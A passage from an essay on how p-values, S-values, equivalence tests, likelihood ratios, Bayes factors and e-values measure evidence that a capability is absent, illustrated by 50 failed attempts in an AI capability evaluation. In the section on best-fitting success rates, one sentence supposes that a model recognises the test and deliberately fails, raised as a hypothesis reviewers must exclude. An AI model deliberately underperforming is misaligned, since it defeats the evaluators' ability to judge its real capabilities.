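If one hypothesis implies another, any support for the first should also support the second. *P Values* (Schervish, 1996) showed that p-values can break this rule. For example, given the 50 failures, the hypothesis that the success rate is at least 10 percent has a p-value of 0.005. A common two-sided test of the hypothesis that the rate is exactly 10 percent doubles this to 0.010, because it also allows for results that are too high. If larger p-values meant more support, the narrower hypothesis would have twice as much support as the broader one it implies.

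Schervish mentions an American employment case in which the choice of test mattered. A statistician had to explain to the judge why the one-sided test, with a p-value of 0.037, was the right one when a two-sided test gave 0.074.

Some statisticians think single values and ranges are too different to compare, so Schervish constructed a case with two ranges. Someone observes 2.18 from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The p-value is 0.0502 for the hypothesis that the mean is between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.0498 for the hypothesis that it is between −0.82 and 0.52. A researcher who uses the 0.05 cutoff would reject the wider range but not the narrower one inside it. *A classical measure of evidence for general null hypotheses* (2012) gives an example with two means, in which the p-values count against the means being equal but not against both being zero.

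Greenland replies that Schervish used the wrong kind of p-value, one that comes from tests designed to make good decisions over many repeated samples. He recommends what he calls divergence p-values, which measure how far the data are from the nearest value that the hypothesis allows. These are 0.093 for Schervish's narrower range and 0.097 for the wider one, so the wider range correctly gets the larger p-value. In the 50-failure example, the divergence p-value is 0.010 for both "exactly 10 percent" and "at least 10 percent".

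Schervish had considered this solution but did not find it very useful, because every range that contains the observed value gets a p-value of 1. Greenland accepts that consequence and interprets a p-value of 1 as meaning that the data are compatible with the hypothesis, which is much weaker than supporting it. This makes p-values consistent, but only as measures of evidence against a hypothesis.

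### The effect of sample size

Kager and Meester compare the hypothesis that a coin is fair with a rival hypothesis that every chance of heads from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. For several numbers of tosses, they find the result that comes closest to favouring neither hypothesis.

| Tosses | Heads | Likelihood ratio, rival over fair coin | p-value for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 1.29 | 0.115 |
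| 1,000 | 460 | 0.97 | 0.012 |
| 100,000 | 49,474 | 1.00 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000,000 | 498,172 | 1.00 | 0.00026 |

Getting 49.8 percent heads in a million tosses would be surprising if the coin were fair. But any particular result is also very improbable under the rival hypothesis, which treats every number of heads as equally likely. The two hypotheses therefore explain the result about equally well, even though the p-value for the fair coin is tiny.

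This comparison depends heavily on the choice of rival hypothesis. In Kager and Meester's most extreme example, 100 billion tosses give a p-value of less than one in a million, yet the likelihood ratio slightly favours the fair coin. If the rival is instead a coin whose chance of heads exactly matches the observed proportion, the same data favour bias by about 230,000 to 1. That rival has an unfair advantage because it was chosen after the tosses. But the example shows that a p-value isn't automatically discredited when a likelihood ratio disagrees with it.

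A 2017 post on the Error Statistics blog, *The “P-values overstate the evidence against the null” fallacy*, asks why a method that can test a single hypothesis should have to agree with methods that only compare hypotheses. This is a reasonable defence of significance tests, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to compare the hypothesis that a capability is absent with the hypothesis that it is present.

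A p-value of 0.05 is usually weaker evidence than people assume. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculates that in a well-designed experiment it favours a real effect by only about 3 to 1, not the 19 to 1 that many readers infer. Held reports that if we start from even odds, the hypothesis of no effect still has a probability of at least 20 to 32 percent after a p-value of 0.05, depending on which alternative hypotheses we consider. Kager and Meester show that, with a large enough sample, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 can't correspond to a likelihood ratio above 7.5 for any alternative.

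That last limit requires a fairly large expected number of successes, so it does not apply to runs in which every attempt fails. Such a run with a p-value of 0.05 has only about three expected successes, and its likelihood ratio is 20.

### P-values and likelihood ratios in published research

Arno, Blackmore and colleagues (2026), in *p-Values Are Not Evidence*, examined how often p-values and likelihood ratios disagree in practice. They collected 1,084 test statistics from 130 papers, using one issue of each of five ecology and environmental journals from 1999, 2009 and 2019. For 855 of these statistics, they had enough information to calculate a likelihood ratio, usually by working backwards from the published test statistic. Each ratio compares the best-fitting model that includes an effect with a model that leaves it out, so larger values favour an effect.

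For most results, the likelihood ratio was close to 1/p. Some agreement was inevitable, because both numbers came from the same test statistics. But in ten cases, the ratio was above 100 although the p-value was above 0.05. Nine of these came from F-tests, which can assess several parameters at once. In another 15 cases, the p-value was below 0.05 but the ratio was below 10.

Arno and colleagues conclude that p-values measure uncertainty and likelihood ratios measure evidence, and that researchers should report both. But their examples don't always favour the likelihood ratio. In a study of salmon, the ratio for an interaction between release site and parentage was about 25, which they call strong evidence, but the p-value was 0.38. If there were no interaction, a ratio that large would occur about 38 percent of the time. A model with more adjustable parameters fits random variation better,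 so its best-fit ratio tends to be high even when the effect isn't real, and only the p-value corrects for this.

The 15 cases with small p-values also depend partly on the cutoffs. In a large study of a single effect, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a best-fit ratio of only about 6.8, so any p-value between about 0.03 and 0.05 would count as a disagreement.

The comparison also can't show how well either statistic measures evidence that an effect is absent. A best-fit ratio of this kind is never below 1, because adding an adjustable effect to a model can't make its best fit worse.

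### S-values and their zero

The best-developed repair is the S-value, −log₂ p. Rafi and Greenland (2019), in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science*, explain it with coin tosses. Suppose we test whether a coin is biased towards heads, and it lands heads s times in a row. The probability of this with a fair coin is 1/2ˢ, so the S-value is s bits, one for each head. A p-value of 0.05 gives 4.3 bits, so it is barely more surprising than four heads in a row.

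The 50 failures give 7.6 bits of evidence against a success rate of at least 10 percent, 0.72 bits against a rate of at least 1 percent, and zero bits against strict absence. The first two figures are also the bits of evidence favoring strict absence over success rates of exactly 10 percent and 1 percent.

An S-value of zero means that the test found no information against the hypothesis, not that it found evidence for it. Rafi and Greenland illustrate the difference with a study of antidepressant prescriptions in pregnancy and autism in children. The study estimated a 61 percent higher rate of autism diagnoses after such prescriptions, with a p-value of 0.0505 for no association, and the researchers concluded that there was no association. The S-values were 4.3 bits against no association, 1.4 bits against a doubled rate, and zero against an increase of 61 percent. The zero doesn't establish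 that the true increase was 61 percent, because in this kind of analysis the best-fitting value always has an S-value of zero, however small the study.

If every attempt fails, the best-fitting success rate is zero, so the S-value against strict absence is zero whether there was one attempt or a million. It would also be zero if the model's tools had been disconnected throughout. Rafi and Greenland make the more general point that data can support a hypothesis only if we take the background assumptions for granted.

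Rovetta argues that S-values have a constant unit, since going from 9 to 10 bits adds as much information against a hypothesis as going from 19 to 20. That is true if we measure information in coin tosses, but it is less clear that each bit is the same amount of evidence. In Kager and Meester's nearly neutral results, the S-value against a fair coin rises from 3.1 to 11.9 bits while the likelihood ratio stays close to 1.

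S-values from separate tests can't simply be added either. Greenland and Rafi (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, calculate that each test gives an average of 1.44 bits against even a true hypothesis by chance, so the sum grows with the number of tests. Suppose evaluators split the 50 failures into two runs of 25. Each run gives 3.8 bits against a success rate of at least 10 percent. Greenland and Rafi's general method for combining tests gives only about 5 bits, while treating the attempts as a single run gives 7.6. The general method gives less because it doesn't assume that both runs have the same success rate.

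Rovetta also denies that any universal scale can show how many bits are enough. The number needed depends on the consequences of being wrong, so four bits might justify a warning about headaches but not a conclusion about a life-threatening reaction.

### Equivalence testing

P-values measure only evidence against a hypothesis, so a researcher who wants evidence that an effect is absent has to test the hypothesis that it is present. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do this by requiring evaluators to reject the hypothesis that the success rate is at or above a threshold. In studies with human participants, the corresponding method is an equivalence test.

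Researchers choose a margin, the largest effect they are willing to ignore. They then test whether the true effect could be at or above the upper margin, and separately whether it could be at or below the lower one. If both p-values are small, they conclude that the effect lies between the margins. The larger p-value is the p-value for the whole procedure.

Suppose participants with access to a model score 1 percentage point higher on a laboratory task than those without it, and the margin is 10 points either way. The table uses a normal approximation to compare a larger trial with a smaller one.

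| | Larger trial | Smaller trial |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | 1 point | 1 point |
| Standard error | 4 points | 8 points |
| p-value for no effect | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| p-value for an effect of 10 points or more | 0.012 | 0.13 |
| p-value for an effect of −10 points or less | 0.003 | 0.08 |

Neither trial shows a significant effect, and the smaller one has the higher p-value under the hypothesis of no effect. Anyone who read a higher p-value as stronger support for that hypothesis would prefer the worse trial. The equivalence test ranks the trials correctly, because only the larger one can reject effects outside the margins at the 0.05 level. Safety evaluators who worry only about a model helping people cause harm need only the test against the upper margin.

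Thompson (2006), in *Critique of p-Values*, proposes reporting two p-values, one for a hypothesis and one for its opposite. Evidence for a claim requires a small p-value for its opposite and at least a moderately large one for the claim itself. In the larger trial, the p-value is 0.012 for an effect of at least 10 points and 0.988 for a smaller effect, which is evidence for the smaller effect. In the smaller trial, the values are 0.13 and 0.87, and 0.13 is not small enough to count as evidence for the smaller effect.

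A small trial may be unable to pass an equivalence test, whatever its result. Greenland gives an example in which the margin equals the standard error. Even if the estimated effect is zero, the p-value is 0.16, so the researchers can't conclude equivalence at the 0.05 level. He considers this appropriate, because such a trial can't distinguish an effect inside the margin from one just outside it. The smaller trial in the table has the same problem, since its p-value couldn't have been below 0.11.

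The conclusion also depends on the margin. If the researchers in the larger trial had chosen 5 points instead of 10, the p-value would have been 0.16 and they could not have claimed equivalence. Researchers therefore need to set the margin before they see the data, and to base it on how much help would be dangerous. They can't establish strict absence by setting the margin to zero, because no finite trial can rule out every effect above zero.

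## Likelihood ratios and Bayes factors as a measure of evidence

A likelihood ratio compares absence with presence directly, unlike a p-value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodists as holding that statisticians should ask only whether data support one hypothesis over another, and judge this only by ratios of objective likelihoods. The 50 failures are 194 times as likely if the capability is strictly absent as they are if the model has a 10 percent success rate. If likelihood ratios measure evidence on a proper scale, a ratio of 194 should be equally strong evidence in any other study.

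### Hacking's law and Hacking's doubt

The law of likelihood, which Sober used in the fossil example, comes from *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965) by the philosopher Ian Hacking. Under this law, data favour whichever of two hypotheses made them more probable. Many people who accept the law go further and treat the ratio of the two probabilities as the strength of the evidence.

By 1972, Hacking had given up that further step. In a review of *Likelihood*, a book by the statistician A. W. F. Edwards, he considered the same ratio r occurring in two unrelated statistical models and wrote, "I know of no compelling argument that the ratio r 'means the same'" in both (quoted in Vieland 2016, *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*).

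Hacking's example appears in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a post on the Error Statistics blog. An army captures an enemy tank at random and finds the serial number 2,176. The numbers start at 1, and the army wants to know how many tanks the enemy has made. If the total is N, each number up to N has probability 1/N, so the capture favours a total of 2,176 over a total of 3,000 by 3,000/2,176, or about 1.38. If someone instead measures the width of a grating, with normally distributed errors, we can choose two possible widths so that the measurement favours one over the other by the same 1.38. Hacking was not inclined to say that the support was exactly the same in both cases.

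This is an intuition rather than an argument, but we can calculate one difference between the two cases. If the enemy had made 3,000 tanks, 73 percent of captured tanks would be numbered 2,176 or lower, and each would favour the wrong total by a factor of at least 1.38. For the grating, consider a measurement that falls exactly on one possible width and 0.8 standard deviations from the other. If the other width is the true one, a measurement would favour the wrong width by a factor of 1.38 or more only 21 percent of the time.

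A likelihood ratio does limit the probability of such errors. Any result that favours a false hypothesis by a factor of k or more is at least k times as probable under the false hypothesis as under the true one. The probabilities of all such results add up to at most 1 under the false hypothesis, so they add up to at most 1/k under the true one. For a ratio of 1.38, the limit is 73 percent. The probability of being misled reaches this limit in the tank example but is far below it in the grating example, so the same ratio can go with very different risks of error.

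Edwards had already conceded in his book that he was not attempting "an absolute comparison of different hypotheses on different data". Vieland thinks this concedes too much, and asks in what sense a likelihood ratio means anything within one study if it can't be compared between studies. On Edwards's view, a reviewer with null results from a biology test and a cyber range could say that each result favours the absence of the capability tested, but not which does so more strongly.

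### Royall's urns

In *Statistical Evidence* (1997), the biostatistician Richard Royall tried to give the likelihood ratio a fixed meaning with an example. Someone chooses one of two urns without telling us which. The first holds only white balls, and half the balls in the second are white. We draw balls one at a time, replacing each one. A white ball is certain from the first urn and has a probability of one half from the second, so each white ball doubles the ratio in favour of the first. According to Evans's lectures, *Theory of Statistical Inference* (2026), Royall considered a ratio of 8 (three white balls in a row) fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 (five in a row) quite strong.

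Readers can then express any ratio as a number of white balls drawn in a row. The 50 failures favour strict absence over a 10 percent success rate about as strongly as seven or eight white balls in a row favour the first urn. They favour strict absence over a 1 percent success rate less strongly than a single white ball favours that urn.

According to Evans, critics object that 8 and 32 seem arbitrary and that nothing makes the urn experiment the right standard. Royall's method of translating ratios into white balls is also circular, because it assumes without justification that ratios are comparable across models. Hacking doubted that a ratio of 8 means the same in two different models. If he was right, 8 might mean one thing for urns and another for a cyber range, and the translation would fail.

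Sober and fellow philosopher Malcolm Forster criticised the law itself in *Why Likelihood?* (2004). They argued that it is right about which hypothesis the data favour, and by how much, only when the competing hypotheses have the same number of adjustable parameters. They judged the law by the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data. The criterion divides a model's likelihood by e, or about 2.7, for each adjustable parameter. A ratio of 2.7 in favour of a model with one extra parameter is therefore cancelled by this penalty. The urn hypotheses have no adjustable parameters, so a ratio of 2.7 between them would need no correction.

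Vieland considers Forster and Sober's objections fatal to Royall's position. The objections defeat any attempt to use urns to calibrate ratios between fitted models, but they don't apply when a reviewer compares strict absence with a success rate of exactly 10 percent, because neither hypothesis has an adjustable parameter. *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’* (2015) quotes a point that Forster and Sober also made in favour of the law of likelihood, that if likelihood is fundamental, we shouldn't be surprised that nobody can justify it by anything more fundamental. That may excuse likelihoodists from proving the law, but it doesn't give them a common unit of evidence.

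Given prior odds, there is a clear sense in which a likelihood ratio means the same thing in every statistical model. A ratio of 1.38 always multiplies the odds by 1.38, so anyone who starts with even odds about the tanks and about the grating ends at 1.38 to 1 in both cases. Likelihoodists can't rely on this, because they want a measure of evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. A safety reviewer can, because she has to reach a view about the AI model anyway.

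### Adding up evidence

Combining data provides a further argument for a real scale. The likelihood ratio for a set of independent observations is the product of the ratios for each one, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms (Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues, 2019, *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*).

This resembles the way we measure rods by laying them end to end. Suppose the strength of evidence, W, depends only on the likelihood ratio and increases with it. Suppose also that strengths add when we pool independent data. Two results with ratios x and y have a combined ratio of xy, so

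W(xy) = W(x) + W(y).

The only increasing functions with this property are W(x) = c log x, where c is a positive constant. Setting y to 1 gives W(1) = 0, which fixes the zero, so we can choose only c, which sets the unit. W is therefore a signed ratio scale, and its sign shows which hypothesis the data favour. This doesn't settle whether zero on the scale represents an absence of evidence.

Alan Turing used a scale of this kind for codebreaking during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later developed it under the name "weight of evidence". They measured evidence in bans, each a factor of 10 in the ratio, and decibans, which are tenths of a ban. The same scale can also be measured in bits, each about 0.3 bans. One white ball from Royall's urns provides exactly one bit of evidence.

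On this scale, each failed attempt adds 0.152 bits of evidence for strict absence over a 10 percent success rate, so 50 failures add 7.6 bits. Because evidence from independent sources adds, the maximum in bits doubled when evaluators added a second, independent set-up.

Additivity also answers part of Hacking's objection. Suppose a red-teaming exercise favours the absence of a capability by a factor of 8, and a separate cyber range favours its presence by the same factor. If the two results are independent given each hypothesis, they cancel exactly, even though their statistical models have nothing in common. In that sense, the two results are equally strong evidence. This test works only when both results bear on the same pair of hypotheses. Hacking's tank and grating examples concern different pairs, so his own case remains open to anyone who refuses to use prior odds.

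Vieland and Seok (2015), in *Statistical Evidence Measured on a Properly Calibrated Scale*, reject additive measures of evidence. They require that the same new data add less when there is already a lot of evidence. For example, five more tails should add more evidence that a coin is biased after two tails in a row than after a hundred. The log likelihood ratio for any fixed bias breaks this rule, because five tails add the same number of bits in both cases.

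Many people will share the intuition that five more tails matter less after a hundred tails than after two, but it may be about belief rather than evidence. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads a quarter of the time, two tails raise the probability of bias to 69 percent, and five more raise it to 94 percent. After a hundred tails, the probability is so close to 100 percent that five more make no visible difference. Vieland (2016) explains that one more tail hardly matters after a hundred "as we are already quite positive that the coin is not fair". That describes how sure we are, which she wants to keep separate from evidence. The rule therefore seems a weak reason to give up additivity.

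### Decibels and the argument from logarithms

Vieland and Seok complain that researchers switch freely between a number and its logarithm with Bayes factors too. They infer that researchers treat the Bayes factor as merely ordinal.

Sound is a counterexample. Physicists measure its intensity in watts per square metre, which is a ratio scale. Acoustic engineers usually report decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the intensity divided by a reference intensity. A rise from 60 to 70 decibels is therefore a tenfold increase in intensity. Using both scales doesn't reduce intensity to a ranking of sounds, because the conversion formula is known and equal differences in decibels always correspond to equal ratios of intensity.

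Likelihood ratios and Bayes factors can work in the same way. They would then be on a log-interval scale, where ratios between numbers are meaningful but differences are not. Houle and colleagues placed body size on this type of scale. Vieland and Seok bet that almost everyone would regard a change in a Bayes factor from 2 to 4 as smaller than a change from 4 to 20, and say that an ordinal or rubber scale could not support this comparison. A log-interval scale does support it, because the first change is a doubling (1 bit) and the second is a fivefold increase (2.3 bits).

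An earlier version of Vieland and Seok's article says that researchers treat the base of the logarithm as arbitrary, and argues that this makes sense only if the scale is ordinal. But changing the base just multiplies every value by a constant, which a ratio scale allows.

The argument is right about one real mistake. Researchers who compare differences between Bayes factors on whichever scale they happen to be using haven't decided what they are measuring. If one Bayes factor rises from 1 to 4 and another rises from 20 to 30, the second has the larger increase in ordinary numbers (10 against 3), but the first has the larger increase in bits (2 against 0.6). The mistake is in how researchers use the numbers, and it doesn't show that the numbers have no unit.

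### The best-fitting success rate

Each hypothesis so far has involved a single success rate. The claim that a capability is present usually covers every rate above zero, or every rate above some threshold, and the probability of 50 failures, (1 − p)⁵⁰, is different for each rate. Vieland notes that Edwards dealt with such hypotheses only through their component parts. For 50 failures, Edwards's approach gives a curve, with a separate likelihood ratio for every success rate, but reviewers usually want one number.

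One option is to represent each hypothesis by the success rate that fits the data best, which gives the maximum likelihood ratio. Bickel (2014) calls this rule the general law of likelihood in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*. If the capability is strictly absent, the probability of the 50 failures is 1. Under the rival hypothesis that the success rate p is above zero, the probability is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which approaches 1 as p approaches 0. The maximum likelihood ratio is therefore 1.

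The maximum likelihood ratio would still be 1 after a million failures. A single success would reduce it to 0, because strict absence makes a success impossible. The ratio can therefore count against strict absence but never in its favour. Vieland compares this kind of measure to a thermometer whose mercury can't recede.

This happens because the rival hypothesis can be chosen to match the predictions of strict absence arbitrarily closely. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* quotes the statistician George Barnard's more general point that there is always a rival hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". For the 50 failures, one such hypothesis is that the model fails these particular attempts and would succeed at all others. A less artificial one is that the model recognises the test and deliberately fails throughout. Both give the 50 failures a probability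 of 1, so the likelihood ratio between either of them and strict absence is 1, and reviewers have to rule them out by other means.

Failures can support the claim that a success rate is below some threshold more strongly than the claim that it is exactly zero. With a threshold of 1 percent, the best-fitting rate below the threshold is zero and the best-fitting rate at or above it is 1 percent. The maximum likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.99⁵⁰, or 1.65, after 50 failures and about 20 after 299. But this ratio uses only the best-fitting rate below the threshold, so it overstates the support for the other rates in that range. For example, 50 failures favour a rate of 0.9 percent over a rate of 1 percent by a factor of only about 1.05.

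Vieland also objects that the maximum likelihood ratio can fall when we add data that point the same way. Suppose a coin gives no heads in ten tosses. The best-fitting coin always lands tails, and it makes this result 1,024 times as probable as a fair coin does. Ten more tosses give three heads, and on their own these tosses favour a biased coin by a factor of 2.3. For all 20 tosses, the maximum likelihood ratio is only 223. Vieland argues that adding weaker evidence for the same conclusion should strengthen the case, just as a matching blood type doesn't weaken a DNA match.

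She attributes the fall entirely to using the best-fitting value, but averaging gives the same pattern. If we give equal weight to every coin biased towards tails, the first ten tosses favour bias by a factor of 186 and the second ten, taken alone, by 1.4. All 20 together favour it by only 88. The three heads rule out the coin that always lands tails and make similar coins much less likely, and those coins were the reason the first ten tosses favoured bias so strongly. The DNA example is different because its hypothesis, that the defendant was at the scene, has no adjustable rate. So the fall seems to be what correct reasoning produces when a hypothesis has many versions.

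### The Bayes factor for 50 failures

A Bayes factor averages over the possible success rates instead of choosing the best one. If every rate between 0 and 1 has equal weight, the average probability of n failures is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

If the capability is present and every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of 50 failures in 50 independent attempts is 1/51. Under strict absence, where the success rate is exactly zero, that probability is 1, so the Bayes factor for strict absence is 51, or 5.7 bits. Unlike the maximum likelihood ratio, the Bayes factor can favour absence, and it grows with every failure.

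Equal weights are a strange choice for a hard task because they put half the total weight on success rates above 50 percent, which few people would have expected. A model that succeeds that often would almost never fail 50 times in a row, so the factor of 51 is largely evidence against those high rates.

Weights that follow a Beta(1, b) distribution can concentrate on lower rates. The weight at rate p is b(1 − p)^(b−1), and the average rate is 1/(b + 1). With b = 1, all rates have equal weight. The average probability of n failures is now

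∫₀¹ b(1 − p)^(n+b−1) dp = b/(n + b),

so the Bayes factor for strict absence is (n + b)/b, or 1 + n/b. With b = 999, the average success rate is one in a thousand, and 50 failures give 1,049/999, or 1.05.

| Weights | Average success rate | 10 failures | 50 failures | 500 failures | 5,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11 | 51 | 501 | 5,001 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 2.1 | 6.6 | 57 | 557 |
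| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 52 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The second row shows how much the averaging matters. Fifty failures give a ratio of 194 against a success rate of exactly 10 percent, but only 6.6 against a spread of rates that average 10 percent, because the spread includes rates close to zero, at which 50 failures are likely.

The values 51 and 1.05 conflict less than they appear to. If we start with equal weights and the model fails 998 times, Bayes' rule turns those weights into Beta(1, 999). Someone who starts with Beta(1, 999) therefore reasons as if she had already seen 998 failures, so she learns little from 50 more.

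Bayes factors from successive runs can be multiplied only if the weights are updated after each run. Suppose evaluators split the 50 attempts into two runs of 25. With equal weights, each run alone gives a Bayes factor of 26, and multiplying them gives 676 instead of 51. But the first 25 failures shift the weights towards low rates, so the second run contributes a factor of only 51/26, or about 1.96, which brings the total to 51. A reviewer who multiplies the published Bayes factors of two laboratories that tested the same model in the same way may therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

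Bayesians in what *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) calls the objective tradition look for formal rules to set the weights on possible success rates, so that the choice doesn't depend on the analyst. A well-known rule from the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys gives Beta(½, ½), and the Bayes factor for 50 failures is then 12.6. Equal weights might also seem to represent ignorance, but what counts as equal depends on how we describe the rate. If we give equal weight to each order of magnitude from one in a million up to certainty, the Bayes factor is only 1.5. Jeffreys designed his rule to give the same answer under every such description, but this doesn't make it a sensible guess about how often a dangerous model would succeed.

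A Bayes factor for strict absence is therefore hard to interpret without its weights. Evaluators could report it for several sets of weights, or report the whole curve of likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own weights.

### A stronger result for a narrower claim

Schervish showed that p-values can appear to give a narrow hypothesis more support than a broader one that includes it. Michael Lavine and Schervish showed in *Bayes Factors: What They Are and What They Are Not* (1999) that Bayes factors can do the same.

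The same evidence can have a larger Bayes factor for a claim than for a broader claim that follows from it. Suppose, with numbers chosen to show this, that out of 10,000 models, 9,989 succeed 10 percent of the time, ten succeed 1 percent of the time and one never succeeds. If we pick a model at random and it fails all 50 attempts, the Bayes factor is 174 for "it never succeeds" but only 124 for "it succeeds at most 1 percent of the time".

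A Bayes factor measures how much the odds change, not how high they end up. The probability that the model never succeeds rises from 0.01 percent to 1.7 percent, while the probability that it succeeds at most 1 percent of the time rises from 0.11 percent to 12 percent. The broader claim is still more probable because it includes the narrower one, but its odds have grown by a smaller factor. If a developer reports a larger Bayes factor for a stronger claim of absence, that doesn't show that the stronger claim is more probable.

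Chugg and colleagues note that the maximum likelihood ratio doesn't have this fault. In the same example it gives 1.65 for the narrow claim and 194 for the broad one. But it cannot favour strict absence once we allow every success rate above zero, so reviewers have to accept one problem or the other.

### E-values

Chugg and colleagues compare p-values, likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and a newer statistic, the e-value, on 21 criteria taken from rival schools of statistics. None of the four satisfies all the criteria. An e-value is the money a gambler has after starting with one dollar and betting against a hypothesis. The gambler expects no profit from these bets if the hypothesis is true, so a large profit is evidence against it.

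Suppose the hypothesis is that the model succeeds at least 10 percent of the time. A permissible bet turns each dollar into 1/0.9 dollars, or about $1.11, if the next attempt fails, and into nothing if it succeeds. A gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything each time has about $194 after 50 failures. The likelihood ratio for strict absence over a 10 percent success rate is also about 194. The two match because a likelihood ratio against a single fully specified hypothesis is always an e-value.

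The returns on successive bets multiply. If one laboratory turns $1 into $5 and another makes a new, independent bet that turns each dollar into $4, the combined e-value is 20. This e-value is valid even if the second laboratory ran its test only because the first result looked promising. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5 percent, however long the betting continues. Evaluators can therefore stop whenever they like and keep this guarantee, which an ordinary p-value doesn't offer.

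A low e-value doesn't support the hypothesis, because the gambler may simply have bet too little. Someone who stakes only a tenth of her money on each attempt has $1.74 after the same 50 failures, and someone who never bets still has $1, whatever the model does. Chugg and colleagues explain that a low value can favour the tested hypothesis only if its reciprocal is a valid e-value against a rival hypothesis and that rival is a serious account of the world. The second condition can fail even when the first holds. For example, other researchers found that ordinary file-compression software could shrink the output of standard random number generators. That is strong evidence that the output wasn't random, but nobody thinks the compression software describes how the output arose.

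When the tested hypothesis covers many success rates, the guarantee against misleading Bayes factors holds only on average over the weighted rates, not for each rate. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts fails 50 times in a row 95 percent of the time. Each time it does, a Bayes factor that weights all success rates equally favours strict absence by a factor of 51. Most of the rates in that average are far higher than one in a thousand.

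An e-value has to be valid for every success rate that the hypothesis allows. The hypothesis that the rate is above zero includes rates so low that 50 failures are almost certain, so no permissible bet against it can leave the gambler with more than the starting dollar after those failures. An e-value therefore can't provide evidence of strict absence, but it can provide evidence of practical absence. Betting against a success rate of at least 1 percent turns the dollar into $1.65 after 50 failures and about $20 after 299.

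## Whether evenly balanced data amount to zero evidence

A likelihood ratio of 1 is zero bits of evidence. A reviewer can get that ratio because she has no relevant data or because she has a lot that favour neither hypothesis. In *Absolutely Zero Evidence*, Vieland and Seok argue that these seem to be different states, so a scale that assigns zero to both may not have a proper zero. If they are right, bits show which hypothesis a test favours but don't measure how much evidence the test has produced.

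### The die and the coin

The clearest example comes from a draft that Vieland wrote alone in 2018, an earlier version of Vieland and Seok's article. Suppose we want to know whether a coin lands heads a quarter or three quarters of the time. If we roll a die instead of tossing the coin, the rolls are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If we toss the coin 20 times and get 10 heads, the ratio is also 1, because a half is midway between a quarter and three quarters.

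We learn nothing about the coin by rolling the die, however often we roll it. But if we toss the coin another 20, 40 or 100 times and half the tosses are still heads, we learn that neither hypothesis fits. Vieland writes that "the strength of the evidence against both of them is increasing", while the logarithm of the ratio stays at zero.

Her argument has five steps:

1. A ratio scale of evidence must give the value zero to the least possible evidence.
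2. Evidence falls to its minimum as the amount of relevant information vanishes.
3. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio or Bayes factor approaches zero as the information vanishes, but it is also zero at the transition point, however much data we have.
4. Having balanced data is a different state of evidence from having almost no data.
5. Zero on the logarithmic scale therefore doesn't always mean the least possible evidence. On a proper scale, the evidence at the transition point would grow as data accumulate.

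Few statisticians would dispute that less information means weaker evidence, and the behaviour of the logarithm is simple arithmetic, so the argument depends mostly on whether balanced data and missing data are different states of evidence. A measure that can reach zero in two ways isn't necessarily flawed. Physicists can approach zero kelvin by lowering a system's entropy or its pressure, but both methods lead to the same physical state.

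The coin example is a special case because both hypotheses can be false. Vieland and Seok also consider whether a coin is fair or biased towards tails by some unknown amount, one of which must be true if we rule out a bias towards heads. With equal weight on every possible bias, the Bayes factor is 1 at about 39 percent heads after 50 tosses and about 41.5 percent after 100. This point keeps moving towards 50 percent as the tosses continue, so no coin with a constant chance of heads would keep giving results that match it. If the results kept matching it anyway, we would begin to doubt that the chance of heads was constant, a doubt that rolls of a die could never raise.

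The 2018 draft states outright that the two ways of reaching zero lead to different states. In the 2023 article, Vieland and Seok write more cautiously that these "appear to be two different states", and that nobody can settle the matter without a general theory of evidence. They also call it debatable whether information that casts doubt on a whole statistical model should count as evidence about the hypotheses within it. This version is easier to defend, but it no longer establishes that the logarithm has the wrong zero, only that nobody has shown its zero to be the right one.

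### Vieland's four patterns

Vieland had already proposed a measure that grows at the transition point. She began with intuitions about a coin that is either fair or biased towards tails, and suggested that any measure of evidence should follow four patterns:

- If the proportion of heads stays the same, more tosses give stronger evidence for whichever hypothesis the data favour.
- If the number of tosses stays the same and the proportion of heads rises from zero to a half, the evidence for bias weakens until the transition point, and then the evidence for fairness strengthens.
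- If the proportion of heads stays the same, each further batch of tosses adds less evidence than the one before. This is the pattern that additive measures break.
- If either the number of tosses or the proportion of heads changes, the other must change to compensate if the evidence is to stay constant.

She then looked for a formula that follows all four. For any set of tosses, we can plot a curve of how strongly the data favour each possible bias over a fair coin. The maximum likelihood ratio is the curve's greatest height, and the average likelihood ratio is its average height. Vieland's measure, RLR, is the maximum divided by the average.

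Suppose a coin gives 2 heads in 10 tosses. The best-fitting chance of heads is 20 percent, which the data favour over a fair coin by a factor of 6.9. The average factor over all chances of heads from 0 to 50 percent is 4.0, so RLR is 6.9/4.0, or about 1.7.

For a given number of tosses, RLR is lowest at a particular proportion of heads, which Vieland and Seok treat as its transition point. Its value there is about 3.1 after 50 tosses and 4.2 after 100, so by this measure balanced data are stronger evidence when there are more tosses. Vieland says this kind of reasoning doesn't prove that RLR is the correct measure. She compares it to an early thermoscope, an instrument that showed whether something was getting hotter but had no reliable unit.

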